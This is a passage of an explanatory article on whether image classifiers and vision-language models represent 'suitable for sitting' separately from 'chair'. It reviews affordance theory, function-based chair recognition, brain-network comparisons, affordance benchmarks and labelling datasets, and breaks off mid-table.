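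Even features with similar directions may have different effects, because they can be active in different parts of a picture. Li tested the effects directly by removing a feature, then separately removing its match from another run. If δ is the change that the first removal causes in the network's output and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

summed over the test pictures. Li accepted a match if ε was at most 0.25. A match with the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

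| Layer and dictionary size | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder's directions were random or when Li shuffled the matches, so the recurring features are not a coincidence. But in the middle layer of DINOv2, more than nine in ten features failed to recur in at least one other run, and 208 of that layer's 512 pairs with closely matching directions also failed. A designer who finds a feature for seats in one run should therefore look for it in others before relying on it. She would also have to test how it affects her classifier's answers, because Li measured the output of general image networks, not decisions about a class.

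### How to distinguish "sittable" from "chair" inside a network

The designer of the "sittable" classifier can apply these methods to her four groups of pictures: chairs that a person can sit on, chairs that a person cannot sit on, and other things of each kind. She first finds a sitting direction by fitting a linear boundary between sittable and unsittable things, with equal numbers of chairs on both sides so that recognising chairs does not help. She then finds a chair direction by fitting a boundary between chairs and other things, with equal numbers of sittable things on both sides.

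She should then test the sitting direction on new objects. A stricter test is to fit the direction only on objects that are not chairs and see whether it still separates sound chairs from broken ones. If it does, the layer contains information about sitting that is not specific to chairs, though the classifier may not use it.

To find out, she removes each direction in turn. If v is the direction and m the average activation over all four groups, she replaces each activation vector x with

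x′ = x − ((x − m) · v) v.

Every picture then has the same value along v, and all other directions are unchanged. The two hypotheses predict different results.

| Change to the activations | If the classifier uses sitting | If the classifier uses chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sitting direction | Scores of sittable and unsittable things move closer together | Little change |
| Remove the chair direction | Little change | Scores of chairs and other things move closer together |
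| Move a broken chair along the sitting direction | Its score rises | Little change |
| Remove a random direction | Little change | Little change |

If the two directions are not at right angles, removing one also removes part of the other. The designer should therefore check that she can still decode chairs after removing the sitting direction, and decode sitting after removing the chair direction. If neither removal has much effect, the classifier may be using another direction that carries the same information.

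Kim and colleagues' method can also compare two concepts directly, by fitting the boundary between examples of one and examples of the other. Here the examples should be garden walls and broken chairs, because ordinary pictures of seats and of chairs would mostly show the same things. Moving an activation from the broken chairs towards the walls makes it more typical of sitting and less typical of chairs. The score should rise if the classifier relies mainly on sitting and fall if it relies mainly on chairs.

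Even a clear result for sitting might come from a simpler cue, such as a flat surface near the ground. Researchers can test this by comparing pictures with edited copies, for example a bench and the same bench covered with spikes, with its height and shape unchanged. If the network isn't relying only on the simpler cue, the score and the activation along the sitting direction should both be lower for the spiked bench.

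The designer might also find no common sitting direction, while a sparse autoencoder finds separate features for chairs, steps and low walls that each raise the score. Removing the chair feature would make the classifier reject chairs but still accept low walls. Such a classifier would have learned a list of seats and could classify everything on it correctly. To find out whether it had learned anything more general, she would have to test it on a kind of seat missing from the training pictures, such as a fallen tree trunk.

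## Defining a place suitable for sitting

The psychologist James J. Gibson, who introduced the idea of affordances in the 1970s, defined a seat by its layout rather than its name. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he wrote that a surface affords sitting if it is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high to the person. It may be a natural ledge or a manufactured couch, and its colour and texture do not matter. *Understanding Human Context in 3D Scenes by Learning Spatial Affordances* (Piyathilaka and Kodagoda, 2019) quotes this passage to explain a program that searches rooms for seats. Several such programs try to compute the category from a definition.

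### What Gibson's conditions depend on

The height condition depends on the sitter's body. In *Affordances*, Chemero (2024) describes a person seeing a bench about 45 centimetres high as a place to sit, but Gibson points out that knee-high for a child is not knee-high for an adult. A labeller therefore needs to know who is supposed to sit on a 25-centimetre step before labelling it. People take their own bodies into account in such judgments. In 1984, in the first published experiment on affordances, Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights, and their answers were correct and depended on their leg length. The "extended" condition also depends on the body, since the surface needs room for the sitter's pelvis and thighs.

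Whether a surface counts as rigid depends on the load. A cardboard box supports a cat but not an adult. Taken literally, the rigidity condition would exclude sofas, which Gibson counts as seats, so it must mean that the surface holds the person up, even if it sinks a little.

The other conditions depend on the state of the scene. A chair lying on its side has no horizontal seat, and a chair piled with books has no free flat surface. A chair pushed under a table satisfies all five conditions because Gibson's list doesn't include free space for the legs and torso, but nobody can sit on it until someone pulls it out. A label for sitting can therefore become wrong when someone moves the chair or puts something on it, even though the label "chair" stays correct.

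Gibson's conditions describe ordinary seats well, but people also sit on surfaces that don't meet all of them. The seat of a Balans chair slopes, a saddle is curved, and the floor is below knee height.

His remark about colour and texture also needs care when applied to photographs. Colour and texture don't make a surface a seat, but they may be the only visible evidence that it is rigid. A bank of snow and a limestone ledge, for example, can have the same outline. Texture is therefore useful to a classifier of photographs, even though it isn't part of the definition.

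Psychologists disagree about what an affordance is. Chemero describes one view that it is a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass, and another that it is a relation between the object and an animal. The dispute matters little for labelling, because the designer has to specify the sitter's body under either view.

### Categories built around a goal

According to Chemero, an affordance does not change with what the perceiver needs, so an apple affords eating even to someone who isn't hungry. Suitability for sitting does depend on the sitter's needs, since a kerb is good enough for tying a shoelace but not for an afternoon's reading. In this respect, places suitable for sitting resemble a kind of category that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described in the 1980s, such as foods to eat on a diet or things to save from a burning house. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science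 calls these categories goal-derived. Their members may have little in common apart from their relevance to the goal, as with the children, pets and family heirlooms that someone would save from a fire.

People judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. In ordinary categories such as mammals, the best examples share the most features with other members, which is why a dog seems more typical than a dolphin. Barsalou found in 1985 that typicality in goal-derived categories was predicted by how close a thing came to an ideal, the property that would best serve the goal, and by how often people had met it as a member of the category. Resemblance to other members did not predict it. The ideal for diet food, for example, is zero calories, which hardly any food has. Ideals also mattered in ordinary categories, such as nutritiousness in vegetables. A network trained on examples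 of seats will probably learn features that most of them share, such as a backrest, but a boulder without one may serve a tired walker well.

A category can have a sharp boundary even when some members seem more typical than others. Seven may seem a better example of an odd number than 10,007, but both are odd. The boundary of "suitable for sitting" is gradual because the useful properties come in degrees. If someone lowered a bench to the ground one centimetre at a time, it would not suddenly become unsuitable at any particular height. The designer therefore has to choose a cut-off or ask for graded labels.

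Barsalou's account of how people construct these categories can help with that choice. People combine constraints, which a member must satisfy, with optimisations, which make one member better than another. For a seat, supporting the person's weight is a constraint and a convenient height is an optimisation. A yes-or-no label suits a constraint, and a score suits an optimisation.

### Possible, safe, comfortable and permitted

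*HIS-GPT* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about people in three-dimensional scenes. One of its example questions is "I'm feeling a bit tired, where can I sit down?" A person who asks this probably wants a place where sitting is possible, safe, comfortable and allowed. The word "suitable" covers all four requirements, which often conflict. The table gives plausible answers for an adult who wants to sit for half an hour. "Safe" here means without injury or damage, including damage to clothes.

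| Place | Possible | Safe | Comfortable | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty park bench | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kerb of a busy road | yes | no | no | yes |
| Freshly painted bench | yes | no | yes | no |
| Neighbour's garden wall | yes | yes | no | if the neighbour agrees |
| Armchair reserved for someone else | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cane chair with a rotten seat | no | no | no | yes |

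With a single label, "not suitable" could mean, for example, that a place is dangerous, reserved or uncomfortable. A network trained on such labels would have to learn one category that excludes some kerbs because of traffic and some armchairs because they are reserved. If some annotators considered comfort and others considered only whether sitting was possible, walls would also get inconsistent labels, even if no one made a mistake.

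A designer could avoid this by writing a narrower definition, for example that an adult of average size could sit down there immediately, without moving anything, and stay for five minutes without injury or damage. This definition specifies the body, the load and the state of the scene, which answers the first two questions. The designer can label comfort and permission separately.

### Recognising chairs from measurements

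Computer scientists began turning definitions like Gibson's into programs long before large image datasets existed. Stark and Bowyer (1991) wrote one that recognised chairs without storing the shape of any chair. It took an exact three-dimensional description of an object's surfaces and combined five tests: the angle between surfaces, their dimensions, the object's stability, how close its parts were to each other, and whether there was free space around them. The allowed ranges came from ergonomic research.

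The program first searched for a surface of the right width and depth for a seat. It then turned the object to make this surface level, and checked the surface's height and whether there was room above and in front of it for a person's torso and legs. For a chair with a back, it also searched for an upright surface close behind the seat. Because it tried different orientations, it could recognise a chair lying on its side.

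The stability test also took the sitter's weight into account. If the object has mass m and its centre of mass is at c, and a person of mass M sits at p, their combined centre of mass is at

(mc + Mp) / (m + M).

An object stays upright if the combined centre of mass of the object and the person sitting on it is above the area enclosed by the object's points of contact with the floor. For example, a 5-kilogram stool might have feet that reach 15 centimetres from its centre on one side. If a 70-kilogram person sits with their weight 10 centimetres from the centre on that side, the combined centre of mass is 9.3 centimetres from the stool's centre, and the stool stands. If their weight is 17 centimetres from the centre, the combined centre of mass is at 15.9 centimetres, which is beyond the feet, and the stool tips over.

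Stark and Bowyer tested the program on computer models of 101 objects. Several people had designed the objects, and each labelled their own as chairs or non-chairs by intuition. The program accepted 37 of the 38 chairs, missing one because it could not find a continuous seat of the right size. It rejected only 46 of the 63 non-chairs. The other 17, including a waste bin that a person could turn over and sit on, could all serve as chairs in some position.

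Whether these are errors depends on the intended concept. The rules "is a chair" and "could serve as a chair" classify the bin differently, and the program followed the rule it was given. Stark and Bowyer's *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* tested a later version with more categories on over 250 objects, and again found that most of the disagreement with people involved objects that had an unusual but usable orientation. Under the narrower definition above, an upright bin would not count, because somebody would have to turn it over first.

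### Fitting a seated body to a scene

A list of required measurements can grow long because each new kind of seat may need its own rule. Stark and Bowyer had separate definitions for conventional, Balans, lounge and high chairs. Bar-Aviv and Rivlin (2006), in *Functional 3D Object Classification Using Simulation of Embodied Agent*, tested objects with a virtual person instead. If the virtual person can sit on an object, its surfaces must be large enough and at workable angles, so the program does not have to measure them one by one.

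Their program moves the figure around the object in a near-sitting pose, with its arms, legs and back stretched forward. At each position it checks that the body does not pass through the object. It then enlarges the object slightly and checks whether the figure touches it, which would mean that the two were almost in contact. Where the parts of the body used for sitting are in contact, the program leans the figure back, lowers its arms and legs, and scores the resulting pose. Bar-Aviv and Rivlin considered some of the low-scoring poses legitimate improvisations. The program classified computer models and real chairs scanned from one side, provided that enough of the chair was visible, but the paper gives no accuracy figures.

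*What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (Grabner, Gall and Van Gool, 2011) applied the idea to whole scenes and learned from examples what a good fit is. The method placed a seated human figure at many positions in a 3D reconstruction of a scene. According to *Is That a Chair?*, it measured the distance from points on the body to the nearest surface and how far the body intersected the furniture. A statistical model fitted to a few chairs then estimated how typical of sitting these measurements were, which gave a map of likely seats. Grabner and colleagues report that the model generalised very well from chairs to benches and sofas. This makes sense, because the gap between a person's thighs and the seat is about the same on a sofa as on a kitchen chair, even though the two look different.

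Piyathilaka and Kodagoda, who were proposing a rival method, are more critical. They write that the model worked well on artificial scenes but produced many false detections in real ones, and they suggest two reasons. First, the model had learned what sitting positions are like but not how they differ from other positions, so it would still mark the best position it found in a room without seats. Second, it had been trained on isolated pieces of furniture, whereas in a real room the walls, the floor and other objects change the distances.

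Piyathilaka and Kodagoda's program learns from both suitable and unsuitable positions. It moves a skeleton with 15 joints through the room in steps of 10 centimetres, turns it by about six degrees at a time, and classifies each position separately. In a room ten metres square, it classifies about 1.9 million positions. They report promising results in real scenes.

Other researchers described the fit between body and surroundings in more detail. *Detecting Fine-grained Sitting Affordances with Fuzzy Sets* (Seib, Knauf and Paulus, 2016) distinguishes sitting without a backrest, with a backrest and with armrests, which partly indicates comfort. A stool against a wall can offer the first two, because the wall can serve as a backrest. *Populating 3D Scenes by Learning Human-Scene Interaction* (2021) presents a model that learns how likely each point on a body is to touch the scene, and what kind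 of object it is likely to touch. Pacheco-Ortega and Mayol-Cuevas (2023) built AROS, a system that needs only one or a few examples of a pose. It records where the body is close to surfaces and where the space around it is clear, then looks for similar places in new scans. They tested it on three public collections of scanned real environments, and crowd workers judged the results.

A body that fits in a place may still be unable to get there. *Functionality Representations and Applications for Shape Analysis* (Hu et al., 2018) surveys 14 methods that include a human figure, and ten of them consider only static relations between the body and the scene.

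### Simulating a body that sits down

Physical simulation adds gravity, friction and weight. In 2013, Hinkle and Olson dropped simulated spheres onto cups, tables, chairs and sofas, and classified each object by where the spheres came to rest. *Is That a Chair?* replaced the spheres with a jointed human body. It defines a chair as an object that can stand stably on a flat floor so that a typical person can sit stably above the ground, with the buttocks and thighs supported and the torso more or less upright.

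The program first drops the object itself from many orientations and records the poses in which it comes to rest. For each of these poses, it then drops the body 54 times, from 18 directions and three positions. The body has nine rigid parts and no arms or feet. A drop counts as sitting if the joints end up close to those of a model sitting pose, the torso is upright and the thighs are level, the height is within limits, and the right parts of the body touch the object. The quality of a pose is

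S = N H² / (J L),

where N is the number of successful drops, H is their average sitting height, and J and L measure how far the joints and the body's orientation differ from the model pose. The researchers set the thresholds using 20 chairs.

They tested it on computer models of 100 chairs and 200 other household objects. Two of the chairs, one without a seat and one with only two legs, counted as non-chairs because a human annotator had judged that nobody could sit on them. They compared it with two neural networks that classify an object from pictures taken from many angles. The networks trained on 80% of a collection of 9,843 computer models of objects, 889 of them chairs.

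| Method | Objects upright | Objects in random orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with 20 views | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Neural network with 12 views | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Simulated sitting | not tested | 97.7% |

The random orientations explain much of the simulation's advantage, and the networks did slightly better when the objects were upright. Even then, the networks accepted both defective chairs, which the simulation rejected. Two chairs hardly affect an accuracy score over 300 objects, but examples like these distinguish a category based on use from one based on appearance. The simulation also found the correct upright pose for all 50 real chairs that the researchers scanned.

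However, the program excludes some places to sit that its definition includes. For a drop to succeed, the object must touch the body's chest or head as well as both thighs, so a stool or garden wall would fail because it has no back. Removing the chest-or-head requirement might not be enough, because the limp body would probably topple off. The program may also accept chairs too small for a person, because it scales the body to the size of the object. Only the limits on sitting height could lead it to reject a dolls'-house chair. The test could not show whether they would, because the researchers had scaled every model to a normal size for its class.

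The approach later moved from simulation to real robots. In *Prepare the Chair for the Bear!* (2023), a robot arm uses simulated sitting to set unfamiliar chairs upright, and a humanoid robot then seats a toy bear on them. The arm prepared the chairs in every trial, and the humanoid seated the bear in 96.7%. *Mimicking-Bench* (2024) tests whether simulated humanoid robots can sit on varied chairs and sofas, and notes that sofas, which are longer and lower, lead to different poses. In one task in *Language-Forcing* (2026), a humanoid robot walks up to a sofa and sits down. A seat that works for such a robot may not work for a person of a different height or weight.

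Programs still use simple geometric rules like those of 1991. *Splat2Act* (2026) finds places where a robot can put things down. It groups neighbouring pieces of upward-facing surface, filters the groups by size, stability and height, and discards points that the robot could not reach.

Other recent systems produce written reasons instead. When asked which part of a bench is for sitting, the model in *iFlyBot-VLM Technical Report* (2025) selected the seat and justified this by describing it as horizontal, flat, steady and unobstructed, which is close to Gibson's list. But the model had already identified the object as a bench and classed benches as furniture for resting, so its answer does not show whether it could find a place to sit on an object that isn't called furniture.

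### What shape leaves out

Shape is enough to find benches and ledges that no training example resembled, and to reject a chair without a seat, but it provides little information about what a seat is made of. Stark and Bowyer's program assumed that each object had a uniform density and checked whether it would tip over, not whether it would break. *Is That a Chair?* gave every object a density similar to wood's and treated it as a single rigid body. An exact cardboard copy of a chair would pass both tests. Treating objects as rigid also caused false detections when the simulated body leaned back on the open door of a television stand and on a radio's aerial.

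Other senses can supply some of the missing information. *Function-Based Classification from 3D Data and Audio* (Amsellem, Soldea and Rivlin, 2006) combined three-dimensional images with the sound an object makes when struck. The sound helps show what the object is made of, whether it is hollow or heavy, and whether it is firmly attached to its supports.

A bench has the same shape when its paint is wet or when there is a "reserved" sign on the wall behind it. A program that checks for free space might reject a theatre seat with a coat on it, but only because the coat is in the way. If the coat were on the armrest, the program would accept the seat, although a person would still know that someone was coming back.

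A photograph may show the gloss of the paint, the sign and the coat, but it doesn't give heights in centimetres, and a close-up of a dolls'-house chair can look just like one of a full-sized chair. Grabner and colleagues proposed using function alongside appearance, and a program would need both to judge suitability in the full sense.

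## What networks trained on object names represent about use

A designer who wants a classifier for places to sit would probably start from a network that already recognises objects or scenes. The designer can reasonably hope that this network has learned something about use, because a network that separates sofas from bookcases has separated some things people sit on from some they don't. But its training gave it no reason to represent a boulder as similar to a bench.

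### Six ways of moving through a scene

The most detailed comparison of networks with people concerns movement rather than sitting. *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik et al., 2025) compared human judgements, brain scans and neural networks on photographs of places. The question was which of six actions each place allows: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing.

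*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023), an early report from the same project, describes a set of 231 eye-level photographs, with equal numbers of indoor, natural and built outdoor scenes and no prominent objects, people or animals. Online, 152 people marked the possible actions in these places, along with their objects, materials, category and general properties. About 22 people judged each property of each photograph. A photograph's action profile was the share of them who marked each action, such as walking or swimming, as possible there. Twelve other volunteers viewed 90 of the photographs in an fMRI scanner, 18 times each. Depending on the instructions, they reported possible actions, reported objects or did an unrelated task.

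Like Mehta and Bonner, the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They calculated how much each pair of photographs differs in people's answers, in brain activity and in a network's activations, then compared the resulting lists of differences. A swimming pool and a mountain lake, for example, allow similar actions but differ in their objects and materials.

The list based on actions had an average correlation of 0.30 with the lists based on the other four properties, which had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another. The actions a place allows are therefore not just a summary of what it contains. Three brain regions that respond especially strongly to scenes all matched the action list better than any other list. The 2025 paper found that these regions represent actions independently of objects, materials and scene category, whatever task the viewer was doing.

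Bartnik and Groen tested three networks trained to classify scenes, and all three matched the action list much less well than the lists for the other properties. Bartnik and colleagues extended the comparison to networks trained on objects and on several other visual tasks, which also matched actions less well than objects. Training networks directly on affordance labels improved the match with people's answers, as did using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of language about affordances. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, reports the best agreement when visual features were combined with a language model that also accepts pictures. No model fully matched the human judgements.

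In the University of Amsterdam's account of the study, Iris Groen, who led the team, attributes the gap to experience, since people connect what they see with acting in a physical world and AI models cannot. The study did not test this explanation. The improvement from affordance labels suggests the training objective is at least part of the cause, although the networks' internal activations still did not match the brain patterns after this training.

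A network can also score low in this analysis and still contain information about actions, because the comparison mostly reflects whatever makes the activations differ most. If objects cause large differences and possible actions cause small ones, the network's list will mostly follow objects, but a linear classifier might still recover "swimmable" from the same activations. A designer should therefore not expect a sofa's nearest neighbours in such a network to be other places to sit, but she may be able to train a usable classifier on the network's features.

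### A scene network that predicted walkable paths

An earlier result seems to contradict these findings. In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) found that a network trained only to name scenes predicted brain responses related to where a person can walk. They used 50 photographs of indoor places, each with a clear path leading away from the bottom of the picture. People drew the routes they would take, and the researchers converted the drawings into a profile of directions for each photograph, such as left only, or ahead and right.

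The network had five convolutional layers followed by three layers that led to the scene names. Its agreement with the path profiles rose to a peak in the fifth convolutional layer and then fell. Bonner and Epstein suggest that the last layers increasingly represent scene categories, which have little to do with paths. The fifth layer also matched the occipital place area, one of the three scene regions, about as well as any model could, given the variation between the people scanned. It accounted for more than half of what the path profiles explained about that region's activity.

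The two results differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. People can walk in all 50 of the indoor places Bonner and Epstein used, so the only question was where. That depends on the arrangement of floors, walls and doorways, and Bonner and Epstein found signs that the network's relevant features responded to large surfaces and the junctions between them. Those features also help with naming rooms. Bartnik and colleagues asked which actions are possible in a scene. For that question, swimming pools and lakes belong together because people can swim in both, but a scene classifier has to separate them because they have different names.

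The range of scenes probably matters too. Photographs of similar interiors differ mainly in features such as layout, so layout can strongly influence a network's list of differences. Objects and materials vary far more in a collection that also contains forests and streets. *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* helps to separate these explanations because it also asked people to draw walking routes, but used varied indoor and outdoor scenes. The participants chose similar routes, but the networks' features matched these routes poorly, estimated depth slightly better, and the objects in the scene much better. The variety of scenes therefore seems to matter even when the only action is walking. However, the study also tested networks with several training objectives, so scenes may not be the only difference.

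Research on the brain has the same limitation. *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex* notes that its findings and earlier ones about paths are based on a small set of similar indoor scenes with obvious exits. The training task also has some influence. In *Navigational Affordance Cortical Responses Explained by Scene-Parsing Model*, a network trained on scenes explained responses in two of the brain's scene regions better than one trained on objects.

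Pictures that show only living rooms could mislead a designer in the same way when she tests whether a scene network represents where people can sit. The network may appear to do so because the position of the furniture is one of the main things that varies between the pictures. It might still represent a boulder on a hillside as very different from a sofa, though people can sit on both.

### Asking vision-language models where to sit

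Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have learned from far more than class names, including many statements about what people do with things. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training is enough to learn about use. They compared 18 of these models with 2,043 people on 15 tasks, using 40 unpublished photographs of ordinary places. Three of the tasks concerned affordances, the actions a scene makes possible. In one, people and models had to imagine needing a rest and describe every surface where they might reasonably sit, with reasons. In the other two, they had to list possible actions and tell a blind person how to walk through the scene.

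Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's. They converted each answer into an embedding and calculated

(d − L) / (U − L),

where d is the typical distance between the model's answers and people's answers for a photograph. L is the distance between one person's answer and the average of the other people's answers for the same photograph. U is a distance that only 5% of comparisons between people's answers to different photographs exceed. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as another person's would be, and a score near 1 means that they might as well describe a different picture.

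The models scored 0.18 higher on the affordance tasks than on the average of the other kinds of task, and a higher score means answers less like people's. Rewriting the prompts made answers about emotions, sensations and future events more human-like, but it had no detectable effect on the affordance tasks. Newer models did not do significantly better on them either, but this is weak evidence that progress has stopped, because the estimated trend was towards improvement and its 95% range only just included zero. The models tested included GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the scores do not cover models from late 2026.

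To find the cause, Rosenberg and colleagues then replaced the photographs with written descriptions that gave positions and distances, such as an altar 25 metres ahead with seating on either side. When 800 people received these descriptions, their answers about sitting were almost as close to the original human answers as answers based on the photographs, with a score of 0.04. But six models' answers about sitting became less human-like, so poor vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Telling the models that they were standing where the camera was, facing into the scene, helped a little, mainly with sitting.

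The researchers also examined two collections of 12 million picture captions each, of the kind such models learn from. Words related to affordances were only slightly rarer than words about emotions, but the captions seldom addressed the reader as someone who might act, the way how-to articles do with "you". People rarely write down what is obvious to others, such as that a person can sit on a low wall. Rosenberg and colleagues think this sparse evidence contributes to the gap but probably doesn't explain all of it, and that understanding affordances may require experience of acting in three dimensions.

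The measure limits this conclusion because it compares the models' answers with what people wrote, not with what is possible. If a model correctly suggested sitting on a wall that no participant had mentioned, its answer could score as less human-like. The models also wrote about four times as much as people did, though the gap was no larger in the affordance tasks than in the others. The results show that the models describe places to sit differently from people, but they don't show how often the models choose places where nobody could sit.

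### When the name gives away the answer

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this difficulty, but a model may be able to answer from an object's name alone. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) tested vision-language models on the properties, affordances and physical constraints that a robot needs to consider before handling things, and found significant gaps in the models' understanding. For affordances, an annotator listed up to three common actions for each of 115 object classes, such as sitting on a chair, climbing it or putting things on it.

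These labels are assigned to whole classes rather than individual pictures, so a chair with a missing seat would still count as sittable. A model could score full marks by recognising the chair and associating chairs with sitting. The test is useful for measuring general knowledge about objects, but it contains no examples that distinguish "can be sat on" from "chair".

Two studies from 2026 show how much names can matter. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, asked eight models what motion a robot should apply to 19 objects with moving parts. Pushing was correct for eight of the objects, but the models gave this answer only once in 64 attempts. The models had often described a different part from the one being scored. Asked about a camera, they explained how to pick it up, while the expected answer was to push its button. When the prompt named the part, seven of the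 eight models answered "push" for at least seven of these eight objects.

Naming the part might help because the model can then find it in the picture or because a word such as "button" already suggests pushing. A follow-up study in *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026), separated these explanations by naming the part in some prompts and giving its location in others. The table shows how often three models chose the correct action for the same 19 objects.

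| Information given with the picture | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Object's name | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| Object's name and part's location | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| Object's name and part's name | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Object's name, part's name and location | 84% | 68% | 89% |

Always giving the most common action would be right 53% of the time. None of the three models did better than this when given only the location, even though their own answers reproduced the location almost exactly. All three did better when given the part's name, but in this set of objects the type of part always determined the action, so the models could have answered without using the picture.

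GPT-5 apparently answered without relying on the pictures. When Sattigeri removed them but kept the object and part names, its score rose from 13 to 17 out of 19, and it stayed at 17 when the location was also included. GPT-4o mini may have used the pictures, since its score fell from 16 to 9 when it was given only the names and location. With 19 objects and one answer per prompt, differences of a few answers are not reliable, but the control without pictures is a good check for any test of affordances. A correct answer about a photograph of a sofa is not evidence that a model judged the seat if the model can give the same answer without the photograph.

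The models' answers depended on the part named in the prompt, not just on the object's usual action. In 74 further cases, the prompt named a different part of the same object, one that required a different action. GPT-5 gave the new action in 86% of them. However, it failed in all nine cases where the answer changed from pushing to lifting, and in five of these it gave the original part's action. It hardly ever answered "lift" in the study, so a general tendency to avoid that label may explain some of the failures.

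A model's activations can also contain more about a part's use than its written answer does. In *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL which part of an object people use for a given action. As the model wrote each word, they recorded its attention, the weights that determine how strongly each region of the picture influences that word. They kept the attention map for the word that put the most attention on the object. For sitting on a bed, the map highlighted the mattress, and for sitting on a motorcycle, it highlighted the seat rather than the handlebars. This method used no training on affordances, yet it located the relevant parts better than earlier methods trained on pictures labelled with actions.

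For a designer, this suggests that the model has learned useful information about seats, but the question presupposes that sitting is possible. Lee and colleagues also gave the model the object's name and used a second network to outline the object. The method can find where people sit on a motorcycle, but it does not test whether the model can distinguish an intact chair from a broken one.

### Representations organised by use

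Another approach is to train a network on uses from the start. *Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes a network trained to recognise affordances in images so that researchers could look for the features underlying them. In *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026), Siva, Bhatt and colleagues instead reorganised the representations of CLIP, which already places images and text in a common space. Their system, A4D, covers eight affordances, including whether a robot can grasp an object, move it or rest something on it.

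For each affordance, A4D uses two texts, one describing the affordance and the other its opposite. If their representations are z₁ and z₀, the line between them runs in the direction u = z₁ − z₀. A picture with representation z has the position

λ = (z − z₀) · u / |u|²

along this line. The position is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance, and the system answers "yes" if λ is above one half. A cart and a suitcase should therefore both have high positions on the line for "movable", however different they look.

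CLIP does not arrange pictures this way without further training. Siva and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures labelled for each affordance, with the loss

−ln( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₀/τ)) ),

where s₁ is the picture's similarity to the correct text, s₀ is its similarity to the wrong one, and τ is a constant. This is cross-entropy with two texts in place of a list of classes. It moves pictures that share a use towards the same text, even if they have different names.

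| | Original CLIP | GPT-5.4 | A4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar affordances, familiar kinds of object | 48% | 79% | 94% |
| Familiar affordances, new kinds of object | 59% | 79% | 86% |
| New affordances, familiar kinds of object | 31% | 85% | 61% |
| New affordances, new kinds of object | 40% | 83% | 61% |

The result for new kinds of object is the most encouraging, because A4D lost only eight points and still did better than GPT-5.4, a much larger and slower model. A4D had learned something about each affordance that applied beyond the objects in its training pictures. But new kinds of object can look like familiar ones, as a trolley looks like a cart, so the test does not show how much A4D relied on appearance.

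A4D did much worse on affordances it had not learned, so training on the affordances did not produce an understanding of use that extended to other actions. The scores in the last two rows are hard to interpret, however, because one untrained model scored only 18% on new affordances with familiar objects and another scored 71%. A model that guesses can score as low as 18% only if one answer is much more common than the other, so some of the differences may reflect a bias toward answering yes or no.

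A small number of labels fixed much of this. When Siva and colleagues left out one affordance and later added 16 labelled examples of it, average accuracy on that affordance rose from about 70% to over 92%. Adding more examples at once made the network worse at affordances it had already learned. After three rounds of training on all the examples for new affordances, accuracy on the original ones fell from 98.5% to 57.9%. Limiting each round to a few examples reduced this drop.

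Sitting is not among the eight affordances, and the labels describe what a robot, rather than a person, can do. The closest label, "supportable", does not specify an adult's weight. A designer could add a line for sitting by labelling pictures according to whether a person of a particular size could sit on the object shown. If all her positive examples were chairs, the line would probably identify chairs rather than things a person can sit on, as could happen with a concept activation vector.

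## Where labels for use can come from

Many datasets already outline and name the objects in their pictures, so the easiest way to label places to sit is to list the kinds of object people sit on and mark every example as a seat. This method labels broken and reserved chairs as seats and misses any seat whose kind is not on the list. The alternatives are to ask people to mark seats, to record where people sit, or to regroup existing pictures by what the objects are for.

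### Object classes with exceptions

In *Learning to Act Properly*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how often a list of classes gives the wrong answer. Their dataset, ADE-Affordance, adds labels for use to 10,000 pictures from ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with outlined and named objects.

To make the list, three crowd workers named the five most typical actions for each of 150 object classes. The researchers chose sitting, running and grasping, collected the classes that workers had linked to each action, and added a few that seemed missing. The list for sitting includes the floor.

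Annotators then looked for exceptions. They saw each picture with objects from the listed classes in green and all others in blue. They clicked on any green object that a robot should not sit on in that scene and chose one of five reasons: the object no longer works, something is in the way, sitting there would be socially awkward, it is forbidden, or it is dangerous. They could also mark a blue object as suitable. For each exception, they wrote one sentence explaining it and another predicting what would happen if someone sat there anyway.

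For sitting, 52.2% of the pictures contained at least one exception, and 23.2% of the objects in the listed classes were exceptions. A designer who used the list alone would therefore mislabel nearly a quarter of the objects in those classes. Many of these errors are unrelated to shape. For example, Chuang and colleagues describe a chair that somebody has probably reserved by leaving a purse on it.

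The researchers also tested how well programs could predict the labels. Each object has one of seven relations to sitting: suitable, never suitable, or one of the five exceptions. The score averages the share of correct answers for each of the seven relations, so a rare exception counts as much as the common case. The programs in this table received the true outlines of the objects.

| What the program uses | Score |
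|---|---|
| Class name only, looked up in the list | 0.281 |
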